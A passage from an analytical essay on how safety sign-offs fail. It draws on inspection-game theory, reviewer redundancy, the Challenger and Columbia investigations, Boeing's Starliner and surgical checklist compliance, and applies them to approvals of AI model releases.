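Inspection fell when the penalty was high, but much less than predicted. In the sessions that began with the low penalty, the inspection rate typically fell from around 50% to 35% when the penalty rose, and theft fell from about 60% to about 40%. Penalties therefore deterred theft after all, and the researchers' simulations suggest that this was because people don't fully work out how their opponents will respond. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), which reports a later experiment with 200 participants, found that better rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as theory predicts, but also increased inspections, which theory does not predict. These experiments support making checks more worthwhile, but the players were anonymous, had only a few euros at stake and did not have to question their chief executive.

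Theorists have also disputed Tsebelis's result. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) reviews objections by Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen, who argued that penalties matter again if people can break a rule to a greater or lesser degree. A leader can misstate an approval by degrees, for example by saying that the safety team was "looped in". Franckx found that even when people choose among a few fixed options, a large enough change in penalties can alter which options they consider.

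Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also pointed out that the police can announce a policy first and stick to it. A company can do the same with sign-offs. If it commits to checking slightly more than 20% of claims when L is 40, a false claim loses money on average and a calculating leader never makes one. The checks will then find nothing, so colleagues would not keep them up voluntarily, and the company has to require them. The commitment reduces the average combined cost of false claims and checks to the company from 1 per claim in the original game to about 0.2. Penalties reduce the number of checks the company has to pay for. If L were 2, it would have to check more than 83% of claims.

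The checks also have to be hard to predict. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyzed ticket inspections on Munich's public transport after the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of the inspectors' cost. In equilibrium, the fines should have covered all of it. Avenhaus suggests that one reason they didn't is that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and avoided them. Similarly, a leader who knows which colleagues ask for paperwork can make a false claim of approval to someone else.

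### Three reviewers who trust the same sentence

A company might add reviewers instead of checking claims, so that one mistake matters less. If three reviewers each catch 80% of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, all three miss a serious fault only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

But suppose that a tenth of the time, someone wrongly tells all three that another team has already cleared the model, so they skip their reviews and miss everything. The overall miss rate is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or 10.7%, about thirteen times the 0.8% rate without the false statement. Adding more reviewers who believe the statement can't bring the rate below 10%, so it helps much less than adding one who ignores it.

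| Arrangement | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers | 0.8% |
| Three reviewers, all of whom stand down a tenth of the time | 10.7% |
| Five reviewers, all of whom stand down a tenth of the time | 10.0% |
| Three reviewers, all of whom stand down a twentieth of the time | 5.8% |
| Three reviewers, two of whom stand down a tenth of the time while the third always reviews | 2.7% |

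Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Jones (2025), in the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, writes that such failures typically make up a tenth of all hardware failures. Applying that share to reviewers is a milder assumption than the one in the table. If a tenth of each reviewer's misses had a shared cause, the three together would miss about 2.6% of faults, still more than three times the figure for independent reviewers. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for safety reviews.

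The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to people after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make a site less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces much of his argument. Sagan compared guards to aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing gave its 777 two engines after calculating that, with modern engines, more would increase the risk of a serious accident. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for the attackers.

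Sagan's second concern was that guards, unlike engines, know about one another and may relax because others are on duty. Reviewers could do the same. If three reviewers each catch only 60% of faults because they know the others are looking, together they miss 6.4%, while two careful reviewers who each catch 80% miss 4%. His third concern was that people take more risks when they feel protected. A product team that counts on three reviews might send over a model that it would otherwise have tested longer.

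How much these effects matter is an open question. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that Sagan's results depend heavily on his assumptions. In Sagan's example of shirking, every added guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each addition instead lowers effectiveness by 15% of its current level, it never falls to zero. No public data could show which version was right. Bunn added that a larger force can require two people for any critical task, which protects against a single traitor. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan) simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms and found that common-cause failures made security worse and shirking aggravated them, while overconfidence alone did not make the policy backfire. The simulation was built largely on Sagan's own hypotheses, so it is a better test of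 their logic than of whether they are true.

Common-cause failure is the most serious of the three for sign-offs, because one sentence falsely claiming an exemption is enough to stop every reviewer at once, however careful each of them is.

### Reputation, honest mistakes and dependent checkers

The inspection game treats each claim as a single encounter, but leaders and colleagues work together for years. If colleagues learn that a leader lied about one approval, they may not believe the next claim. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) showed that this gives people a reason to be reliable, but can also give them a reason to build a reputation and then exploit it. If a leader values a good name at 40 and a routine launch at 10, checking 20% of claims is enough to deter lying. If a flagship launch is worth 200, the required rate is 200/240, or 83%. Years of accurate claims about small releases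 are therefore weak grounds for skipping the check on a very large one. Reputation also doesn't deter false claims that nobody ever discovers.

Many false claims are honest mistakes, which penalties can't deter in the way the model assumes. These mistakes don't necessarily raise the total rate of false claims. Suppose checking is worthwhile only when more than 5% of claims are false. If 2% are honest errors, leaders who lie when they expect to gain can add another 3% before colleagues respond, so the total is still 5%. If honest errors alone exceed 5%, colleagues should check every claim even if they are sure that nobody is lying. Avenhaus similarly found that passengers who forget their monthly tickets make no significant difference to his results. Checkers also make mistakes, for instance when the panel's page is a day out of date, and a false accusation harms both sides. Even so, in Avenhaus's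 arms-control model, an inspector can secure full compliance by committing in advance to a suitable checking rule.

Fear of offending a leader can deter checking more than a slow process does. Suppose the time spent opening the panel's page lowers a colleague's payoff by only 0.1, but the leader takes any check as an insult, which lowers it by another 2. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 10.5% of claims are false, about twice the 5% threshold in the company where checks were slow but nobody minded them. The colleague may also bear little of the harm. If H is 2 for the colleague instead of 20, and a check lowers their payoff by 1, checking is worthwhile only if more than half of all claims are false. In the first example only 30% of launches lacked an approval, so the colleague never checks, every leader claims approval, and the claim is again no evidence of approval.

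Harsher punishment can make this worse. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a person in power who may abuse several others, each of whom can report it. When the punishment is very large compared with the benefit of the offense, each victim's decision to report depends heavily on whether the others will. The reports are then weak evidence of what happened, and abuse becomes likely. One of their remedies is a smaller punishment. A launch meeting is a different setting, but if one confirmed misstatement would end a chief executive's career, colleagues might also wait for someone else to speak first.

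Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a monitor who fears retaliation. If the authority acts only when the monitor complains, the offender knows whom to blame. They conclude that the authority's response must partly hide what the monitor said, and they advise getting monitors to complain first and increasing enforcement later. Random back-checks, in which someone who gains nothing from the release rechecks a sample of approvals, would provide some of this cover, because the leader couldn't tell whether a particular check was random or followed a complaint.

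None of this works if the leader picks a checker who won't look. This is a danger when those under inspection choose their inspectors, as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose their pollution auditors before a trial of other arrangements. The body that oversees the leader and the checker may not notice. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyzes an authority that sees only how many offenders its monitor detects. A low number can mean that the monitor is strict and few people offend, or that the monitor hardly looks. If two levels of effort would produce the same number, a monitor with no strong personal wish to stop offenses will choose the lower one. A board told of no false approvals this year would therefore also need to know how many approvals the checker examined and who selected those approvals.

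## Accident investigations: what the Challenger and Columbia boards found

Reviewers at every level of NASA's space shuttle program certified in writing that Challenger and Columbia were ready to fly. NASA lost Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with a crew of seven. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the Challenger case from testimony and internal documents, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) does the same for Columbia.

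### Who certified what to whom

NASA's safety check before a launch was the flight readiness review, a series of meetings in which each level certified its part of the shuttle to the level above. Contractors certified their parts first. Morton Thiokol, which made the motors for the two solid-fuel boosters, certified the motors in writing to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Marshall and the other centers then certified their parts to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from Houston. Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, chaired the final review about two weeks before launch. After that, a mission management team handled new problems, and senior officials encouraged people to report them.

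NASA followed these steps for Challenger. Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed the company's certificate on January 9, 1986. He and Mulloy signed the next one on January 15, the day of Moore's review. Together, all the certificates made a stack several inches thick, and the commission found no mention in it of the problem that destroyed the shuttle.

### How damage to the seals became acceptable

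The boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, the second a backup, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. Tests in 1977 showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure, which could leave the backup useless, and in December 1982 Marshall formally stopped counting on it. Much of the paperwork still listed a backup five weeks after the accident.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When gas burned one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they kept flying and later worked out how much damage a ring could take. Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches, but the reasoning still depended on the calculated maximum being right.

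In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far, and soot got past the main rings in both boosters. Thiokol's 18-page analysis for the next flight warned that cold made such leaks more likely. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall had cut the analysis to a single chart for the headquarters review on February 21. The chart did not mention temperature and called the risk acceptable partly because of "redundancy", meaning the backup ring that NASA had officially stopped relying on two years earlier.

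Aldrich's office had also stopped receiving regular reports of such problems. Until 1983, project managers had to report nearly all problems with flight-critical hardware to Houston. A rule change that year, proposed by the Houston center's director of safety, removed most of this requirement. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system. Marshall kept sending monthly lists of open problems to many recipients, but only one copy went to Houston, to an engineer in flight control.

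### The launch constraint

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a joint near the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The primary O-ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas had begun to burn the backup O-ring.

Mulloy and the problem assessment committee at Marshall responded by imposing a launch constraint. Marshall defined a launch constraint as a problem that blocked further launches until engineers had fixed it or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a looser requirement to the commission. He thought he had to "address" the damage at each readiness review by showing that it stayed within earlier experience, and Rogers asked him whether that meant thinking about it.

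Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The waivers were genuine, and he had the authority to issue them. But NASA's rules also required his office to tell Aldrich's office about any constraint, and it did not. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew that the constraint existed. Mulloy had imposed the constraint and could lift it without anyone else's approval, so it lacked the kind of check Sam Altman once proposed for OpenAI's releases, a safety board acting as a "second key".

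In December 1985 Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems in Marshall's tracking system, although he and his colleagues were still looking for a solution. Asked why, he testified, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol passed the request on, and on January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, someone at Marshall recorded that the problem "is considered closed".

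Mulloy and a colleague testified that this entry was an error, because they had refused the request. Mulloy also said the error was why the constraint wasn't mentioned in Challenger's readiness review. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because Moore's review took place eight days before the entry, when the system showed only that Marshall had received Thiokol's request. The commission also found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the briefing documents for any earlier flight, when the problem was plainly open.

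### The night of January 27

On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall to the low twenties overnight, and they arranged a teleconference with Marshall and the launch site. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, said that a cold O-ring would be slower to fill the gap in the joint. He later compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Thiokol had tested this the year before. At 100°F, an O-ring kept contact with metal that was moving away from it. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

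Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Boisjoly could not say how likely a failure was, and someone pointed out that O-rings had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. He later accepted that he might also have said the rule could delay launching until April.

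Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, but the caucus lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of a judgment call, while Boisjoly remembered that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching.

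When the call resumed, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch, saying the evidence on temperature was inconclusive. Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, asked if anyone had further comments, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

Lund later explained his reversal to the commission. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its motors were ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't. With the burden of proof reversed, weak data counted in favor of launching. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied telling them to reconsider, and Hardy said nobody on the call had been kept from speaking.

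### What the top officials heard

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he saw the dispute as a matter for his own level of management, and that it had been resolved there.

At 5 a.m. the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some Thiokol staff had been worried about the cold. Lucas testified that he also heard of an initial recommendation not to launch below 53°F. But they showed him Kilminster's signed page, and Reinartz told him that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed. Lucas was not in the formal chain for the launch decision and told nobody about the concerns. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the launch center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Challenger broke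 apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

The written recommendation made matters worse because it carried an authentic signature from the right person, which let Reinartz present a bitter disagreement as settled. A rule requiring the contractor's signed approval before launch would have changed nothing. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch, so a form with a space for the names of those who disagreed might have made a difference.

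An objection can also be weakened before it reaches senior managers. Ice covered the launch tower on the morning of the Challenger launch. It did not cause the accident, but Rockwell, which built the orbiter, thought it made launching unsafe, and the head of its shuttle division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood this. One of them told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich, NASA's shuttle program manager, took this to mean a small extra risk, since nobody had asked him not to launch. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but it also criticized NASA because it appeared to require the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have required proof that launching was safe.

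No safety officer took part in this. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference. At headquarters, the shuttle's reliability and quality work took up a quarter of one employee's time and a tenth of another's. At Marshall, the head of quality worked for the director who oversaw the hardware's development.

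### Columbia and the foam

Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. On February 1, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through the damage, and the shuttle broke up.

The shuttle's designers had not meant the external tank to shed anything that could hit the orbiter. But foam had come off since the first flight in 1981, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found signs of it on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Technicians repaired the damage after each landing. Over the years, managers came to treat foam as a maintenance problem that took time to fix between flights, and not as a danger to the crew.

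During mission STS-112 in October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off the shuttle's external tank near the struts that joined it to the orbiter, and dented a booster. Managers had recorded earlier losses from that spot as in-flight anomalies, a label that required them to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. This time they did not apply the label. They asked the tank project to find the cause, but they let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight. At the next readiness review, the tank project argued that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk because nothing about it had changed and foam had never caused a disaster.

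That argument shows at most that the next flight was as risky as the previous ones, which nobody had shown to be safe. Linda Ham, who led Columbia's mission management team, looked at the rationale again while the crew was in orbit and called it "lousy" in an email, though by then she was relying on similar reasoning herself.

Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch but could not tell how badly it had damaged the wing. The board traced three separate attempts to get pictures from military cameras or satellites, none of which went through the formal channel. When Ham heard of a request, she tried to find out who needed the pictures. She asked several managers, and none of them said the pictures were a requirement. She did not ask the engineers who were assessing the damage. NASA then withdrew a request that the Air Force had already begun working on.

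The engineers now had to show that the damage was probably dangerous before they could get the pictures needed to find out. The board recognized this as the predicament Lund had faced in 1986, when he was expected to prove that the flight was unsafe. Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to colleagues but never sent it, and later said he had not wanted to go over his managers' heads.

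On January 24 the engineers presented their analysis, which used a computer model meant for much smaller debris. They expected the crew to return safely, but their conclusion depended on large uncertainties. A manager reported the conclusion to Ham's team that morning but said little about the uncertainties, and the team moved on.

### Real signatures and missing objections

Sorting these episodes by the four kinds of false sign-off gives a lopsided result.

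| Episode | Kind |
|---|---|
| Challenger's readiness certificates, silent about the O-rings | Closest to a withheld objection, though the signers thought the damage tolerable |
| Six waivers of the launch constraint | None: genuine decisions that Marshall failed to report upward |
| Tracking entry closing the O-ring problem | Invented approval, apparently through a clerical error |
| Kilminster's signed recommendation, as Lucas heard about it | Withheld objection |
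| "No added risk" after STS-112 | None: a real approval with a poor argument |
| Refusal to get pictures of Columbia's wing | None: nobody claimed to have looked |
| Summary of the damage analysis for Ham's team | Withheld objection, or at least withheld doubts |

The only invented approval was a database entry, which Mulloy blamed on the staff who ran the database. No senior manager seems to have falsely claimed that Thiokol had approved a launch or that the safety office had exempted one. The commission wrote that Moore had been "obviously misled" about the O-rings in 1985, but not intentionally deceived.

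This limits the comparison with AI companies. In the accounts of GPT-4's enhancements and GPT-4 Turbo, the question is whether the reviewers had decided anything, and the shuttle accidents provide almost no evidence of how often executives get that wrong. NASA's paperwork may be part of the reason, because each certificate carried a name and went to the person who needed it, so a false claim about one would have been easy to expose. The accidents more closely resemble OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, when the company had real approvals but gave too little weight to its testers' doubts.

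As with a false exemption, however, the amount of outside scrutiny in both programs depended on a label that the people under scrutiny could choose. Aldrich told the commission that Marshall had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have brought it to him. Sixteen years later, shuttle managers also kept the foam from STS-112 out of the anomaly category. Managers in both programs had the authority to make these decisions, so the exemptions were not false, but they had much the same effect on the people who might have asked questions.

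### Normalization of deviance

The best-known explanation of the Challenger decision comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She described a cycle in which engineers found something unexpected, such as a burned ring, acknowledged that the risk had grown, studied it, and officially accepted it. After the shuttle flew and came back, the accepted damage became part of the standard for judging the next surprise. People inside the organization no longer saw the deviation as one, although an outsider would have. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and she rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

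Much of the evidence fits this account. Marshall and Thiokol discussed erosion in formal reviews, with calculations, and Mulloy defended his reasoning to the commission in detail. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a full history of the damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Managers who thought they were gambling with lives would hardly have presented the evidence so openly. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, described the same drift more harshly as "a kind of Russian roulette".

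Critics reply that Vaughan's theory makes the outcome sound as if nobody chose it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that she had put culture in the place of power. For example, somebody asked Russell to close an open problem, and Mulloy did not report a constraint, though the rules required him to. On the last night, Thiokol's managers heard their own engineers explain the warning sign, so long habit had not hidden it from them. They then left the engineers out of the decision while their largest customer waited on the line.

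Each account seems right about a different period. Normalization explains well why flying with damaged rings seemed reasonable by 1985. It explains the caucus less well, because Lund's first recommendation shows that Thiokol's engineers still considered the cold abnormal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used Vaughan's ideas extensively and said in a statement that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". But Vaughan had worked with the board, so its agreement is not independent confirmation.

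The distinction affects which safeguard is needed. If people have stopped seeing a risk, they need a reviewer who has not grown used to it. When a manager sees the risk and accepts it under pressure, the organization instead needs a rule about who may accept it and who must be told.

### The remedies and whether they held

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programs, whose head would report directly to the agency's Administrator. NASA created the office and hired George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it. By 2003 this independence existed mostly at headquarters. The Columbia board found that the safety staff who worked on the shuttle still depended on the shuttle program for funding and had contributed little to the discussions of the foam.

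The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule, who would own the technical requirements and be the only people able to waive them. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly, a decision previously made by managers, who had not classified the foam loss on STS-112 as one. Headquarters would fund this group directly. The board also recommended that the headquarters safety office control the shuttle program's safety staff and have its own budget.

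NASA adopted a softer version. It first set up a separate technical authority under the chief engineer, then in 2006 moved the role into the engineering departments of its centers, with funding separate from the programs. It also wrote a formal dissent process. People who disagree about an important decision write down the facts they agree on, their opposing positions and their recommendations, then take the document to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to the Administrator.

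An early test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both voted against launching because of remaining foam on the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials put their reservations in writing and did not appeal. The shuttle returned safely, though that does not show Griffin was right. Unlike Moore in 1986, however, Griffin knew who disagreed and why.

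The test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule is a less encouraging example. Starliner took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 for a planned stay of eight to fourteen days. Thrusters failed on the way, and the capsule briefly lost its ability to maneuver. After weeks of argument, NASA sent it home empty in September, and the astronauts came back on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. NASA published an independent team's investigation on February 19, 2026, and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

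In a passage that Roberto (2026) quotes, the investigators found that leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program and Boeing had conveyed a readiness to undock that many colleagues thought premature. According to SpaceQ, they also found overlapping authority, selective sharing of data and a perception that leaders dismissed dissent. Roulette reported for Reuters that one official told them "there wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". Others described yelling in meetings. NASA had had a written path for resolving such conflicts for well over a decade, but it had done little for staff if they could not find it during the most serious dispute in years.

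Starliner was approved for its crewed launch with a propulsion system that lacked the required protection against two failures during the burn that brings the capsule home. The flaw dated from early in development, but SpaceQ's summary of the findings puts its discovery just before the crewed launch. NASA did certify the capsule, but Aerospace America reported that the agency's hands-off oversight of Boeing had left it without the knowledge it needed to do so with confidence.

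Pressure to go ahead came from inside NASA as well as from Boeing. NASA wanted two companies able to fly its astronauts, and Administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency had let that aim influence engineering decisions. The Space Review quoted him as saying witnesses believed that managers in the crew program "could only succeed if Starliner launched". ClickOrlando (2026) reported that he also said NASA should have declared a serious mishap from the start, and that he cited internal pressure to keep Boeing on board. This was the third time a program had kept a serious event out of the category that would have brought more scrutiny.

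Isaacman has reasons to be severe. He was judging decisions made under his predecessors, and he had twice flown to orbit with SpaceX, Boeing's competitor. He chose what to emphasize, but the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office on December 18, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

NASA's handling of Starliner is also some evidence for the reforms. Engineers who distrusted the capsule's thrusters argued loudly for weeks, managers ran more tests, and NASA decided against the people who wanted to bring the crew home in it. In 2003, by contrast, Rocha did not send his email. The memory of two lost crews may explain the difference as much as any procedure does, and the Starliner astronauts had somewhere safe to wait. Still, the officials in charge heard the engineers' objections before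 deciding, which did not happen in 1986 or 2003.

Outside oversight has a mixed record too. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The Rogers Commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joints. In 2003, all nine members resigned after the Columbia board criticized the panel's lack of influence. The panel continued with new members and still briefs Congress. In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), Isaacman told NASA's staff to expect the panel's next briefing and the Starliner report within a week. A panel that meets a few times a year can notice that a program is under pressure, but it is much less likely to find one missing page in a readiness review.

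### Learning only from disasters

Investigators study launches that went wrong, so they cannot say how often the same conduct does no harm. The Columbia board counted about 4,200 shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and about 3,200 of them were flying on waivers, so a waiver alone was a poor warning of disaster. The O-ring constraint had been waived for six flights before Challenger, and all six returned safely. If January 28, 1986, had been warm, Challenger might well have returned safely too, and the public would probably never have heard of Mulloy's call to Aldrich.

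The same bias affects the evidence for the remedies. Nobody has compared programs that had an independent technical authority with similar ones that did not, and NASA flies too few crewed missions for such a comparison to show much. The Starliner investigation is only partly free of this bias. Nobody died, but NASA commissioned the investigation because the flight had gone badly.

Hindsight also distorts the evidence. Marshall's head of quality said after the accident that the O-ring data "just jumps off the page at you", but it had not stood out to him before. Lucas and the launch director both testified that they would have opposed or stopped the launch if they had known more. They may have been right, but by then they had strong reasons to think so. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, disputes the commission's view that the center's managers recognized a hazard and failed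 to communicate it. On that reading, the managers reported what they believed, that the joint was safe enough, and better reporting channels would have carried the same mistaken belief upward.

However, Thiokol already had data in its files on January 27 that linked cold to ring damage. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights, a comparison that takes a few minutes by hand. Three of the twenty launches at 66°F or above had damage to the rings between the booster segments, and so did all four launches at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the results.

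## Hospital checklists: what is recorded and what is done

Unlike accident investigators, hospital researchers can watch ordinary operations, most of which end well, and compare what staff do with what they write down. *Recorded compliance* is how often staff record a check as done, and *observed compliance* is how often an observer sees them do it. The gap between the two is the best available measure of how often staff record checks they didn't do.

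### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the checklist's 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points.

At the *sign-in*, before anesthesia, a nurse and an anesthesia professional confirm the patient's identity, which operation the patient has agreed to, and where on the body it will be. They also go over allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding, and check that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working.

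The *time-out* comes just before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, the team confirms the patient, site and procedure again, and the surgeon, anesthesia staff and nurses each raise any concerns. They also confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

At the *sign-out*, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms aloud that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete and that any tissue samples have the right labels. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

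The time-out resembles a safety gate because the surgeon should not cut until the team has finished it. The check itself is a spoken exchange. In many hospitals, someone, often a nurse, also ticks off the items on a form or computer screen, and that person can tick an item that nobody has mentioned.

### Effects on deaths and complications

Haynes and colleagues tried the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterward. The share who died in the hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

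The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the results, and the staff knew that researchers were studying them. The researchers also tracked six basic safety steps, such as counting sponges and giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% before the checklist to 56.7% afterward, so even in the study that made the checklist famous, more than four in ten patients missed at least one step. The conversations may have helped in ways that the six steps don't capture, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held them.

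A much larger test came from Ontario, which in July 2010 began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before the checklist was introduced with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Given the margin of error, the odds of death could have fallen by about 20% or risen by 3%. The checklist may have saved some lives in Ontario, but it did not come close to halving deaths.

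Hospitals had reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010. If those reports were accurate, the Ontario result is evidence against the checklist's effectiveness. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, did not believe them, as The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues also considered poor adherence a possible explanation, but noted that the checklist may work less well than earlier studies suggested. The hospitals' records could not show which explanation was right because their accuracy was in doubt.

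Urbach and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested the checklist in a randomized trial. A year later, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) published one, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. In this stepped-wedge trial, surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist one after another in random order, so the researchers could compare departments that had it with departments still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a change too small to rule out chance. The trial is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it covered only two hospitals, and the staff knew whether they were using the checklist.

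A 2012 analysis by van Klei, Hoff and colleagues of 25,513 adult patients at one Dutch hospital seems to show that finishing the checklist is what matters. After the checklist became mandatory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Patients with a complete checklist had less than half the odds of dying of patients treated before its introduction (odds ratio 0.44). The odds ratio was 1.09 for patients with a partial checklist and 1.16 for those with none, neither clearly different from 1.

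Those figures are adjusted for measured differences between patients. Urbach and colleagues quote more extreme ones from the same study, 0.23, 1.16 and 1.57, presumably from before that adjustment. A missing checklist is unlikely to raise anyone's odds of dying by 57% compared with a time when no patient had one, so the groups must have differed in other ways. A team operating on someone who is bleeding to death may skip the checklist, and the patient may die of the bleeding. A patient who dies during surgery also never reaches the sign-out, so the checklist stays incomplete. Urbach and colleagues thought this kind of selection probably explained much of the apparent harm from incomplete checklists. It would also inflate the apparent benefit of complete ones.

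### Recorded and observed compliance

Near-perfect records are common. The hospital figures in CMH's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL) Archives* (2023) show a completed checklist for all 7,548 operations in 2016, and for between 97% and 100% of operations in each of the other half-years from 2013 to 2019. Such figures don't show what happened in the operating rooms, so researchers have watched operations in person or recorded them.

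Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, reported on 142 operations at a children's hospital whose own data showed 100% compliance with the time-out. No team completed every item, and on average teams completed four of thirteen. The researchers blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports observations of 294 operations at five hospitals in Britain, where the National Health Service requires the checklist. Teams attempted a time-out in 87.4% of the operations but covered all the required information in fewer than half. They attempted a sign-out in only 8.8%. Teams at one hospital attempted a time-out in every operation, while teams at another did so in 42%. Surgical specialty made no clear difference, which suggests that the hospital's management or culture mattered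 more than the kind of work.

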